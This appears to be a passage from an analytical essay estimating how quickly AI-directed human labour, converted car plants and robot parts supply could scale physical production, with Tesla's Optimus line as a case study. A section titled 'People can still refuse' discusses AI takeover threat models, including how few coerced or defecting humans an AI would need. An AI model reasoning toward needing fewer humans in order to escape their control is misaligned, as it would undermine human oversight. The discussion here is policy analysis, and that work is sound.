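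Shulman had made a similar argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast two years earlier. Even in an advanced factory, he said, workers spend much of their time looking at things or deciding what to change, and only a limited part of it moving their hands. AI could do the looking and deciding. It could watch through the camera of a smartphone on an untrained person's headset and talk them through each movement of a skilled job. The world already has billions of smartphones, so most of the equipment exists.

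Augmented-reality glasses, which also appear in *AI 2027*'s economic zones, could mark the right part in a tray or show how two pieces fit together. Forethought expects further gains from combining the recordings from all the cameras and microphones. AI could use them to redesign the work of a whole factory, or to track everyone on a large project and change the plan as work progressed. For example, if concrete arrived late at one building site, AI could send the waiting crew to another.

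The AI would have to understand the work first. Lee told Asterisk that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the textbooks behind, restarting the factories might take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replied that companies would have trained AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that a more general AI could work it out by trial and error. Cameras on experienced workers would help collect this knowledge and would also record the movements that robots need to learn, which is why workers in *Android Dreams* start refusing to be filmed.

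### The tenfold estimate

Forethought gets its tenfold gain in physical output by multiplying a factor of two for better workers, three for better-run firms and two for additional manual workers. The product is 12, which it rounds to ten.

The first factor comes from differences between workers in the same job. In one study of mostly manual jobs that Forethought cites, a worker one standard deviation above the average produced 1.2 times as much as the average. At three standard deviations the figure would be 1.6 times, and a similar study implies 1.9. Forethought also allows for AI pushing people beyond today's best. But only about one worker in 740 is three standard deviations above the average, so the estimate depends on instruction making almost everyone that good. Instruction through an earpiece can supply knowledge and good judgement, but not strength, stamina or years of practice.

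For firms, Forethought looks at those two standard deviations above the average, which are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive in the studies it cites. It doesn't look at firms three standard deviations above because AI without advanced robots would improve a firm's equipment much more slowly than its planning. But equipment probably explains some of the gap at two standard deviations too, as do location and the prices a firm can charge. If AI closed only a third of the gap between an average firm and one three times as productive, in line with Binder's estimate for plants, the average firm's productivity would rise by a factor of 1.7 instead of three.

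The last factor covers office workers who move to manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones. Shulman was more optimistic on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He guessed that hand movements make up about a tenth of all work, so a rich country could have ten times as many hands doing manual labour. He also thought that AI coaching could make the world's workers five to ten times as productive by bringing them closer to rich-country levels. He called this a naive view, because it ignores the delay in building tools for them. A second or third shift could use machines that now stand idle at night. Beyond that, extra workers would add less output because they would have to share tools such as welding torches.

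The first two factors also overlap, so multiplying them counts some of the same improvement twice. Well-run firms are productive partly because they train and supervise their workers well, and AI instruction is a form of supervision. The table shows how much the total depends on the inputs. Its last row assumes that labour and machines contribute equally to output, so doubling the workers alone would raise output by about 40%.

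| Assumptions | Better workers | Better-run firms | More workers | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's figures | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Low end of the evidence Forethought cites | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2 | About 5 |
| Low end, with no new machines for the added workers | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | About 3.5 |

Even a fivefold gain is too high for the whole economy in the short run, because better instructions for staff can't make a power station generate five times as much electricity. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, even with robots doing the work. Forethought's figure makes more sense as an estimate of what labour could contribute if equipment, materials and energy kept up.

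A small industry could still grow that much by taking workers and materials from larger ones. Going from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 to 1.3 million a year, enough to match the size of the American military in one year, would take 6.3 doublings. AI-directed labour would account for 2.3 of those doublings if it raised output fivefold, or 3.3 if it raised output tenfold. If output otherwise doubled every year, directed labour would shorten the lag by two or three years, provided that parts makers expanded just as fast.

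### Trials of guided manual work

The closest evidence comes from systems that guide people through a single task. In manufacturing, augmented reality reduces time and errors in assembly and maintenance compared with paper or on-screen instructions, according to the review *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (2026). Used for training, it improves performance by about 0.6 standard deviations. In the studies that Forethought cites, one standard deviation corresponds to 20 to 30% of an average worker's output, so if the two measures were comparable, the gain would be 12 to 18%, far less than a doubling. Most of the augmented reality studies are small laboratory experiments, and few measure the productivity of a whole production line, according to the same review.

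Beginners seem to benefit most from augmented-reality guidance. In *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026), 29 scrub nurses worked through a simulated operation with a paper manual and with the guidance. They were significantly faster with the guidance, but the nurses who benefited were mainly those who had used the instrument sets fewer than four times. The turning point came between four and six previous uses.

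Ultrasound is closer to what Shulman described, because the software analyzes the image and gives a novice instructions for moving the probe. In the best-known study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience took a short course and scanned the hearts of 240 patients. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that this figure measures whether the images could answer a few basic questions, not diagnostic accuracy or patients' health.

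Another trial, *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, had an expert and an AI-guided novice scan each of 240 patients. Five cardiologists assessed the scans without knowing who had done them, and their assessments of the two groups didn't differ significantly. When the software chose the moment to record, 99.7% of the novices' clips were of diagnostic quality, compared with 40.5% when the novices chose. The novices may have recorded manually mostly when the software couldn't find a good view, so the gap probably exaggerates how much they depended on it.

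Results were weaker in rural and remote communities. People with a day of in-person training and some online mentoring got diagnostic-quality images 72% of the time from one angle and 55% from another, according to *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*. Practice still mattered, as the odds of a good scan were nearly three times as high from a user's 11th scan onwards.

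Guidance can also slow people down. In *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant*, a study of a common abdominal scan, novices took a median of 85 seconds with AI and 53 without it. More experienced trainees took 44 seconds with AI and 28 without it, and neither group's images improved significantly. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality*, Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026) tested 14 novices and 10 experienced doctors in training on a view of the heart. AI improved only the experienced group's images. However, the review *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* cites randomised trials in which real-time guidance made novices faster or improved their images.

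All of these systems are much cruder than an AGI, which could answer questions, notice that someone was confused and explain the step differently, so their results are a poor guide to how much AI direction could eventually help. But following an instruction always takes some time, and people who already know a job usually have less to gain. The trials give decent support to the idea that AI could move office workers into unfamiliar manual jobs, but little support to the idea that it could double the output of people already trained for those jobs.

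### Thousands of people or tens of millions

Cotra, who works at METR, and Lee, a journalist, also discussed in Asterisk how many people working under AI direction an AI-run economy would need. They mainly discussed AI that could maintain and expand itself with no human help. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Cotra then proposed an easier milestone, in which a thousand unskilled people wearing head cameras and earpieces do the physical work that AI still can't.

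Lee agreed that AI could run a society through people working under its direction a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. He thought the AI would need tens of millions of people. If it needed only a thousand bodies, he said, it could use humanoids that broke down every week and keep repairing them. The interim stage is shorter in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where people start taking instructions in mid-2028 and realise by late 2029 that they are obsolete.

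Cotra said she was imagining thousands of people working alongside millions of robots. The people would do the leftover jobs, like moving things between machines in an almost fully automated factory. Lee still disagreed, because the leftover jobs are scattered around the world. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there gets stuck. He was less sure of his own number by then, and said it might be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

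Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99% of a typical job. If the starting number is 20 million, the AI economy would still need 200,000 people at 99%. Getting down to 2,000 would require machines to do 99.99% of the work in an economy that stayed the same size. Lee is more convincing about the first years after AGI, since the last 1% would include many of the most awkward and remote jobs. Cotra wants someone to map the whole production chain and track how the number changes, which would be more useful than either guess.

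### People can still refuse

Cotra wants to know how many people AI would still need because a small number would be dangerous. She told Asterisk that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few coerced people or willing defectors could make an AI takeover possible. Tens of millions would be much harder to coerce. Lee didn't think people would put up with an AI telling them exactly what to do, and hoped they wouldn't.

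A ruler who wants obedient enforcers has the same problem. An AI can tell a police officer through an earpiece whom to arrest, but the officer can still refuse, as the soldiers in Madagascar did when they were ordered to shoot at protesters. AI direction might still make refusal less effective, because a government could more easily replace skilled people who resigned with willing but untrained people, and constant monitoring would make reluctance harder to hide.

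Working under AI direction could also give people more power for a while. Binder thinks more workers might crowd into factories during the investment boom, and Forethought says wages for physical work might rise, though it expects AI direction to make workers more interchangeable. While robots were scarce, a government would need the cooperation of both its soldiers and the people building the robots, so a strike at a gearbox factory, for example, could delay the machines meant to replace both groups.

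The published scenarios and analyses contain little about people serving as soldiers or police under AI direction. Forethought concedes in a footnote that higher productivity might come with a loss of freedom, but it discusses directed people only as workers. In *AI 2027*, the AI directs factory builders rather than soldiers. Davidson's research on coups, including the 80,000 Hours episode on *how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, is mostly about a later stage, when AI removes the need for other people to take part.

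In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and could win the race to industrial dominance even if they lost the race to AGI. A government that could order people to wear cameras and follow an AI's instructions might well build robots sooner, but it would need human police to enforce that order until it had the robots.

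## Converting car factories: the historical record and the estimates built on it

People working under AI direction would still need factories, and car plants are the obvious ones to convert. They are large, they already put motors, batteries and electronics together, and car makers have switched to making weapons before. *AI 2027* and Shulman both rely on converting them. Benjamin Todd gives the clearest calculation in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, and concludes that converted car plants might be making a billion humanoid robots a year in under five years.

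### From 90 million cars to a billion robots

The estimate by Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, starts from robots that can do many of the physical jobs people do now, as do the growth calculations.

Todd thinks robots would be so cheap that employers could soon want a billion a year. A humanoid now costs about $100,000. Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper each time production doubled, and if robots did the same, a thousandfold rise in output would cut their price to about $10,000. A robot at that price, working day and night for three years, would cost 40 cents an hour, or about twice that with maintenance.

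Todd estimates robot production from the total weight of cars made each year. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg of machinery. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, so the same weight would make 1.7 billion robots. Todd assumes conversion would halve this capacity, leaving about 840 million, which he rounds up to a billion.

Todd did not calculate the five-year figure. He notes that car companies switched to planes and tanks "in a matter of years" during the Second World War, and asks readers who know about manufacturing how feasible a conversion would be. He expects a much longer wait without the car plants. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years. His lower bound for growth is 30% a year, which many large companies have sustained. At that rate, it would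 take 44 years. He guesses that a superintelligence could expand production 2 to 10 times faster than any past expansion.

### How many robots for each car?

One of Todd's readers pointed out that people would still want cars, so some plants would keep making them. Todd replied that converting half the plants would still give half a billion robots. Another reader thought that a kilogram of humanoid needs about twice as much processing as a kilogram of car, because it has more joints and needs lighter materials. Todd agreed that he should have included this. Together, the two corrections cut his estimate from 840 million robots to 210 million. Todd also mentioned a suggestion that making a billion robots a year would take ten times the lithium the world now produces.

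An estimate based on floor space is much lower than one based on weight. RoboFab, a humanoid robot factory owned by the American company Agility, covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume it could reach 60% of the target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot. Car plants make about 0.1 cars per square foot, so a converted plant would make roughly one robot for each car it used to make, as *AI 2027* assumes. The table applies each ratio to 90 million cars.

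| Basis | Robots per car | Robots a year if every car plant converted |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, with no loss (Shulman) | 17 | 1.5 billion |
| Weight, with half lost (Todd) | 9 | 840 million |
| Todd's figure, with twice the processing | 5 | 420 million |
| Floor space (Denain and Rivière) | 0.9 | 80 million |

Floor space is probably the better guide for the first plants. Workers assemble robots joint by joint, and a small joint can take as long to fit and test as a large one. But RoboFab now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so even the lowest row depends on a twelvefold improvement that Agility has not yet achieved.

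The ratio of robots to cars matters a great deal for replacing the world's workers but very little for replacing an army, which depends far more on how soon the first few converted plants could reach full output. At 0.9 robots per car, the United States could make 1.3 million robots a year, one for each American on active duty, by converting about an eighth of its car plants. At Todd's ratio, it would need to convert just over 1%.

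### How fast output has grown in emergencies

Manufacturers would have to increase output tenfold every year to get from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years. One of Todd's readers suggested that rate for a wartime effort without superintelligence. After a quick look at the data, the reader thought combat aircraft production had risen about tenfold in the first year or two of the war, then roughly doubled each year.

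That pattern supports tenfold annual growth for a couple of years, but not for five. If output grew tenfold a year for two years and then doubled every year, it would reach a billion in 12 years. Todd replied that five years of tenfold growth sounded like a lot, and that wartime industry hadn't quite achieved it.

Denain and Rivière compiled growth rates before and after several demand shocks. The last two columns of the table apply the later rate to 2025's output of 16,000 humanoids.

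| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Years to 1.3 million robots a year | Years to a billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 4.3 | 10.7 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 6.8 | 17.1 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0x | 4.65x | 2.9 | 7.2 |
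| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0x | 1.7x | 8.3 | 20.8 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 15.8 | 39.8 |
| The reader's guess | – | 10x | 1.9 | 4.8 |

No case comes near tenfold growth. If robot output grew as fast as American tank production did, it would reach about 29 million a year after five years, which is 3% of Todd's billion but 22 times the number of Americans on active duty. The record therefore counts against a billion robots in five years, unless something better than wartime planning directs the work, but not against an army's worth of robots within three or four years of robots becoming good enough to be worth making.

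Artillery shell production may be the best comparison for a country that is rearming but not at war. Shells are far simpler than robots, and the United States and Europe badly wanted more of them, yet output grew by only 70% a year. Unlike governments in the 1940s, neither ordered its car makers to switch to military production. Even with heavy government spending in wartime, the American synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing.

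The low growth rate for drones, 1.32x a year, is probably a poor measure of how fast Ukraine expanded production. Denain and Rivière also report that production of these drones began in artisan workshops and rose to over two million a year, which is impossible at that rate unless the world total already included many drones from elsewhere.

Humanoids may beat these rates at first, since their output has been growing fourfold a year in peacetime. Denain and Rivière consider this pace anomalous because the numbers are so small. They multiply the existing yearly growth factor for each type of robot by 1.4 to 2.2, instead of applying the wartime rates directly. That range is how much the shock multiplied growth factors in the cases they consider most comparable. Multiplying fourfold growth by 2.2 would give nearly ninefold growth, so the reader's guess is defensible for a year or so. Such growth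 gets harder to sustain once the industry has used up its suppliers' spare capacity.

Denain and Rivière aren't sure whether the wartime cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide to robot production. A machine that could do most manual work might attract more money than any war, but a wartime government can order whole industries to change what they make, and it keeps buying what they produce. Output in the wartime cases dropped sharply as soon as demand went away, and investors who expected the same to happen to robots would build fewer plants.

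### From decision to full output at a single plant

Industry-wide growth rates don't show how long any one plant takes. The usual example is Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, which was newly built rather than converted from a car plant. Ford started building it on Michigan farmland in the spring of 1941, completed the first bombers there in the autumn of 1942, and reached full output of one bomber an hour in 1944. This took three years, nearly half of which came after the first bomber.

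Modern plants have opened much faster, though the usual figures measure only the time to first output or close to it. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. That is within Denain and Rivière's range for China, although 10 to 12 months is more usual there. Refitting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, compared with two years or more for building a new one. Ford's three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville took 8 to 10 months to switch from petrol cars to electric ones.

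Conversion could therefore save a Western country more than a year, but it would save China almost no time, because China can build a new plant about as fast as anyone can refit an old one. The Louisville figure is also an optimistic estimate for converting a plant to make robots, because Ford was replacing one car with another and could keep many of its suppliers and methods.

### Tesla's Fremont line

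Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, is a more direct test. In 2026 Tesla removed its Model S and Model X production line and began installing one for Optimus robots in the same space. It designed the new line to make a million robots a year, according to Developments Today's *Tesla shifts factory planning toward humanoid robots*.

Musk's earlier forecasts for Optimus had been poor. According to Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, he said in January 2025 that Tesla would build 10,000 that year, then admitted in January 2026 that none were doing useful work. *Elon Musk predicts 'agonizingly slow' Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by then he was also warning investors to expect an "agonizingly slow" start.

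The physical conversion went quickly. The City of Fremont's *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line* (2026) announced Tesla's choice of site on 28 January and stressed that the Model 3 and Model Y would stay in production there. EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026) reported that Tesla ended regular production of the Model S and Model X in early April and had built the last of them by 10 May. Noqta's *Tesla Tears Down Its Model S/X Line in 46 Days* (2026) reported Tesla's statement that it dismantled the old line in 46 days. In July, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) still listed the Optimus line as under construction but promised production "soon".

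| Step | Plan | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| A line for a million robots a year | By the end of 2026 (October 2025 plan) | Most of it installed by October 2026 |
| Conversion | Four months (April 2026 plan) | Three to five and a half months after the last car |
| Start of production | Late July or August 2026 | Tesla announced it on 21 October 2026 |
| More than 1,000 robots a week | By the end of 2026 | Several hundred a week in August |
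| 20,000 robots a week | No firm date | October 2027 at the earliest |

The October 2025 plan comes from Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The date production started is uncertain by a couple of months. Citing the news site The Information, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla's output rose from a few dozen Optimus robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Some of these robots may have come from a pilot line that InsideEVs says Tesla already had at Fremont. Even on the later date, Tesla took under nine months to go from announcing the site to starting production, in line with other American refits.

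Several hundred robots a week is at least 15,000 a year, which is about as many humanoids as the world made in 2025 but less than 3% of what Tesla designed the line to make. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla has installed the "vast majority" of the line, but that Musk expects to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach the full rate. If Tesla was making 300 a week in August, it would have to double its output about every ten weeks to reach 20,000 a week by October 2027.

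Tesla has committed itself to much less than Musk has. Its October update called the line an "Early Ramp" and gave no capacity or production rate (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). In December Musk again said that Tesla would build a useful Optimus at scale in late 2027, but he gave no number of robots (Hale, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, 2026). There is a recent precedent for delay. Tesla took more than a year to get from the first Cybertruck to meaningful volume, even though it already knew how to build cars.

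If Tesla reaches a million a year in October 2027, it will have taken about 21 months from announcing the site, compared with three years at Willow Run. That would be 1.7 times as fast, without AGI, but well short of the fivefold speed-up in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo uses Musk as his example of an unusually fast industrialist, so Fremont is a fairly demanding baseline for a superintelligence.

Most of the remaining delay comes from the robot rather than the factory. In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026), a Tesla engineer names the hand and some custom gears as the hard parts. The fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear. Musk also wants to be sure a robot won't wear out after a month, and says Tesla is still designing the AI. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks to collect training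 data, because it has no working fleet to learn from. For now it uses most of its robots for testing and training, and they aren't the version it intends to sell.

Fremont is therefore an imperfect guide to what would happen after AGI. Tesla has little reason to make 20,000 robots a week while they can't do general work, and a company with a finished design and unlimited orders would expand faster. AGI might also fix the software within weeks, but it would help less with the gears, which would still need months of testing.

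Tesla's new plant in Texas will show how much time conversion saves. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that construction began at the end of March 2026 and that most of the main steel structure was up by 20 September. Tesla expects production to start around the summer of 2027, according to Digital Today, and plans an eventual capacity of 10 million robots a year. A July start would come about 16 months after construction began, which is twice as long as in Shanghai and about seven months longer than the refit at Fremont, but faster than most new Western plants.

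### What carries over from a car plant

The building, the power supply and much of the workforce carry over. Tesla moved workers and engineers from the Model S and X to Optimus, and dozens more from the Model Y. It could also keep making its most popular cars at the same site. One of Todd's readers argued that the components carry over too, since cars and humanoids both use batteries, motors, chips and sensors, and neither needs the cleanrooms of a chip factory. The giant presses that cast car bodies are among the most expensive machines in a modern car plant, and humanoids don't need them.

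The Model S and X assembly line doesn't carry over to robots, and Tesla scrapped all of it. This weakens any estimate that assumes a manufacturer can convert a car plant's capacity to another product by weight. In the year to March 2026, Tesla made about 50,000 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Y, and only some of them came from this line. A million robots a year would be at least 20 for each car the line made, even higher than Shulman's ratio. The old line was probably running well below capacity, so this comparison overstates the gain. Still, if Tesla reaches a million a year, estimates based on floor space will turn out to be far too pessimistic. At several hundred robots a week, the ratio is still below one.

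Suppliers are the part of car manufacturing that carries over least to robots. Local officials said that robots would need different suppliers from cars, according to Humanoid Guide's *Tesla Fremont to End Model S and X*. Lambert reports that Optimus suppliers have struggled to maintain quality at volume and that workers have had trouble with misaligned parts on the line. A reader of Todd's article had predicted this kind of problem, arguing that the factory is rarely the bottleneck because a car plant depends on several layers of suppliers across a region and stops when any of them runs short. He also thought that robots were closer to surgical robots and chip-making equipment than to cars, that each would need a long calibration, and that going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years.

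His 20-year figure seems wrong. He was picturing a hand-built machine with 240 separate joint movements, whereas Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 gearboxes in a typical humanoid, and Tesla already makes hundreds of robots a week. But he seems right about suppliers, because a converted plant can't build robots faster than its slowest supplier delivers parts, and gearbox makers have no equivalent of a spare car factory to take over.

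Armies would also gain less from converted car plants than construction firms would. The reader who expected tenfold growth had in mind a basic robot for factories and building sites, which could stay plugged in, work at half speed and wear out after a year. He explicitly left out the ability to hike through wilderness for two days. A robot soldier might need that ability, so the cheapest design to mass-produce in a converted plant could be useless on patrol.

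## Robot output today and the parts that limit it

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how many its supply of parts could support, to see how far parts makers could keep up with converted car plants. Their doubling times are for yearly output and are based on the trend from 2022 to 2025.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
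| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Counting only wheeled robots and drones, manufacturers already make about four million robots a month. The million a month in *AI 2027* is therefore impressive only if those robots are far more capable than a robot vacuum cleaner.

Other counts for 2025 are close to these. The Chinese robotics site CNMRA reports 82,000 quadrupeds, about 80% of them in China. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots, 11% more than the year before, and now have five million in operation, according to *Press Releases* (2026) from the IFR, the industry's international federation. The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 humanoids, according to Fortune (2026), while its competitor IDC counted about 18,000, according to CGTN's *IDC report*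 (2026).

### Humanoids in 2026

Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month doubling time for humanoids because output started from a very small number, and because past sales, mostly for research or marketing, are weak evidence of demand for robots that can do useful work. Extending the trend gives about 75 million humanoids worldwide in 2031, a figure they consider speculative. They don't dismiss the trend entirely, though, because manufacturers have not yet had much reason to invest in automated production lines. They have more confidence in the trend for quadrupeds, which already have practical uses and now cost as little as $1,600.

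Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The third-quarter pace is equivalent to about 64,000 a year. The rise from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half to 16,000 in the third quarter implies a doubling time of about eight months. One quarter is weak evidence of a slowdown, but Denain and Rivière had assumed that the doubling time would lengthen to about nine months by the end of 2027.

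Counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). Another Chinese industry group put the figure above 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). That is one doubling, so choosing the wrong count would move a forecast by only six to nine months. Shipment counts can also miss robots that a manufacturer keeps, as Tesla does with most of its Optimus robots.

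Few of the new humanoids do industrial work. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of those shipped in the first half were used for entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, about 4,000 robots in total. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve customers in parks, shops and other public places. Denain and Rivière's doubts about the trend therefore still apply. Greeting visitors to a park requires much less endurance and judgement than patrolling it.

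Market analysts who don't assume a sudden leap in capability expect much slower growth. IDC (2026) forecasts over 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030. Reaching that from the third-quarter pace would take three doublings of about 15 months each. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to ship 446,000 in 2030, not counting robots they keep for themselves, according to an article carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). The bank has repeatedly raised its forecasts, so these numbers may also be too low.

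### The gearbox ceiling

Denain and Rivière calculate a ceiling for each part by dividing the world's yearly output by the number that one robot needs. The part with the lowest ceiling limits production. For example, the world makes about three million planetary reducers a year and a humanoid needs six, so there are enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year that current supply could support |
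|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Gearboxes for joints that bear weight, such as the thighs | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | Gearboxes often used in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | Compact gearboxes for wrists and fingers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | Measure the twisting force in a joint | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | Measure a joint's position | 1.25 million |
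| Planetary roller screws | Turn a motor's rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | Drive the joints | 4.5 million |

Most other parts are plentiful. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Supplies of batteries, bearings and wiring could also support a tenfold, perhaps even a hundredfold, rise in robot production.

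The real ceiling is below 500,000, because the calculation allocates the world's entire supply of parts to humanoids. An industrial arm has six or seven servo motors, according to a parts list by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If each motor has one reducer, the 600,000 arms installed in 2025 used about four million, nearly a quarter of the world's 17 million. Quadrupeds use the same parts, and making 750,000 of them would take all the planetary reducers. However, the ceilings for sensors, screws and motors may be too low, because their makers publish little about their output.

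Gearbox supply is not yet limiting humanoid output, which is only about an eighth of the ceiling of 500,000 a year. Output would reach that ceiling in early 2028 if it doubled every six months from the third-quarter pace, or in late 2028 if it doubled every nine months.

At 500,000 a year, manufacturers could make 1.3 million humanoids, one for each American on active duty, in just over two and a half years. This assumes that one country gets all of them and that the assembly plants, which would have to be built first, are already running.

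### What better hands would cost

These calculations are for a fairly cheap robot without dexterous hands. Each hand of Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, the units that move its joints. Denain and Rivière estimate that if enough manufacturers made hands this complex, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

The basic humanoid in this estimate has 22 reducers, 12 of them strain wave reducers. If the total tripled to 66, with all the extra ones being strain wave, the production ceiling would fall from 500,000 humanoids a year to about 210,000. If each of the 100 actuators in a pair of hands needed its own strain wave reducer, the ceiling would fall to about 107,000. Even these figures may be too high, because finger gears are much smaller than those in other joints and existing production lines may be unable to make enough of them.

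Denain and Rivière aren't sure that hands would slow early growth much, since warehouses and light manufacturing can use simpler ones. Better software can also make up for crude hardware. For example, the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Simple hands are more useful for guard duty and surveillance, which need little dexterity, than for arrests, where a robot may have to hold a struggling person without injuring them.

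### How fast gearbox makers could expand

Reducers need precise machining, but they are far easier to make than computer chips. Their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres, and the factories don't need clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily and accepting low profits. They also work close to their suppliers and customers, which lets them improve designs faster than the established Japanese companies.

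The Chinese company Leaderdrive has roughly tripled its share of China's market for strain wave reducers since 2018, according to the newsletter The Body Problem. But Han's Motion, another rising Chinese manufacturer, made only a little over 80,000 reducers in 2023, enough for about 7,000 humanoids at 12 per robot.

Without a demand shock, Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a shock, enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

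If output had doubled by the time a shock hit at the end of 2027, it would still have to grow 5- to 15-fold in the next three years, or 1.7- to 2.5-fold each year. Artillery shell production recently grew at the lower rate, and American fighter plane production in the Second World War grew slightly faster than the higher rate. The range is therefore reasonable, but the upper half requires something close to wartime mobilisation. Growth also depends on how quickly toolmakers can deliver the machines that cut and grind the gears.

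### Three years after a demand shock

Denain and Rivière then estimate yearly production rates for the end of 2030, assuming a demand shock at the end of 2027. They expect the world to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year when the shock hits, which would require output to double only about every ten months from the third-quarter pace.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
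| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Making more than 15 million humanoids a year would require things to go unusually well, especially for reducers, and the robots would probably need simple hands. Denain and Rivière first estimated 10 to 30 million a year from past demand shocks, but lowered that because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of fast growth. Drone makers can raise output sooner because they depend less on purpose-built plants.

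Suppose humanoid output stayed at 200,000 a year through 2028 and then grew at a steady percentage rate. Manufacturers would make 1.5 to 2.3 million humanoids over the three years if output ended in the "clearly achievable" range, and 3.2 to 5.2 million if it ended in the "plausible" range. In the first case, an army that wanted 1.3 million would need more than half of world output over those years, while businesses competed for the same robots.

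Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Even if the world total reached two million, the American military could get very few of them unless American production grew much faster than Chinese production.

Floor space and labour are less of a problem. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They estimate that 40,000 people could build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The estimate for running them looks too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people in its 70,000-square-foot factory, and the same density across 110 million square feet would mean nearly 800,000 workers. Larger plants should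 need fewer people per robot, and even 800,000 workers is a small number for a country like China.

Denain and Rivière's estimates may be too slow for a world with AGI, because they assume ordinary human management and no robots building robots. Robots could eventually build factories, make parts and collect training data, but Denain and Rivière expect this to speed up production only after the first few waves. Better management could help sooner, for example by finding and fixing delays at hundreds of suppliers at once.

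The estimates are shorter because they assume unlimited money from the first day and count the three years only from when robots are good enough to be worth buying in the millions.

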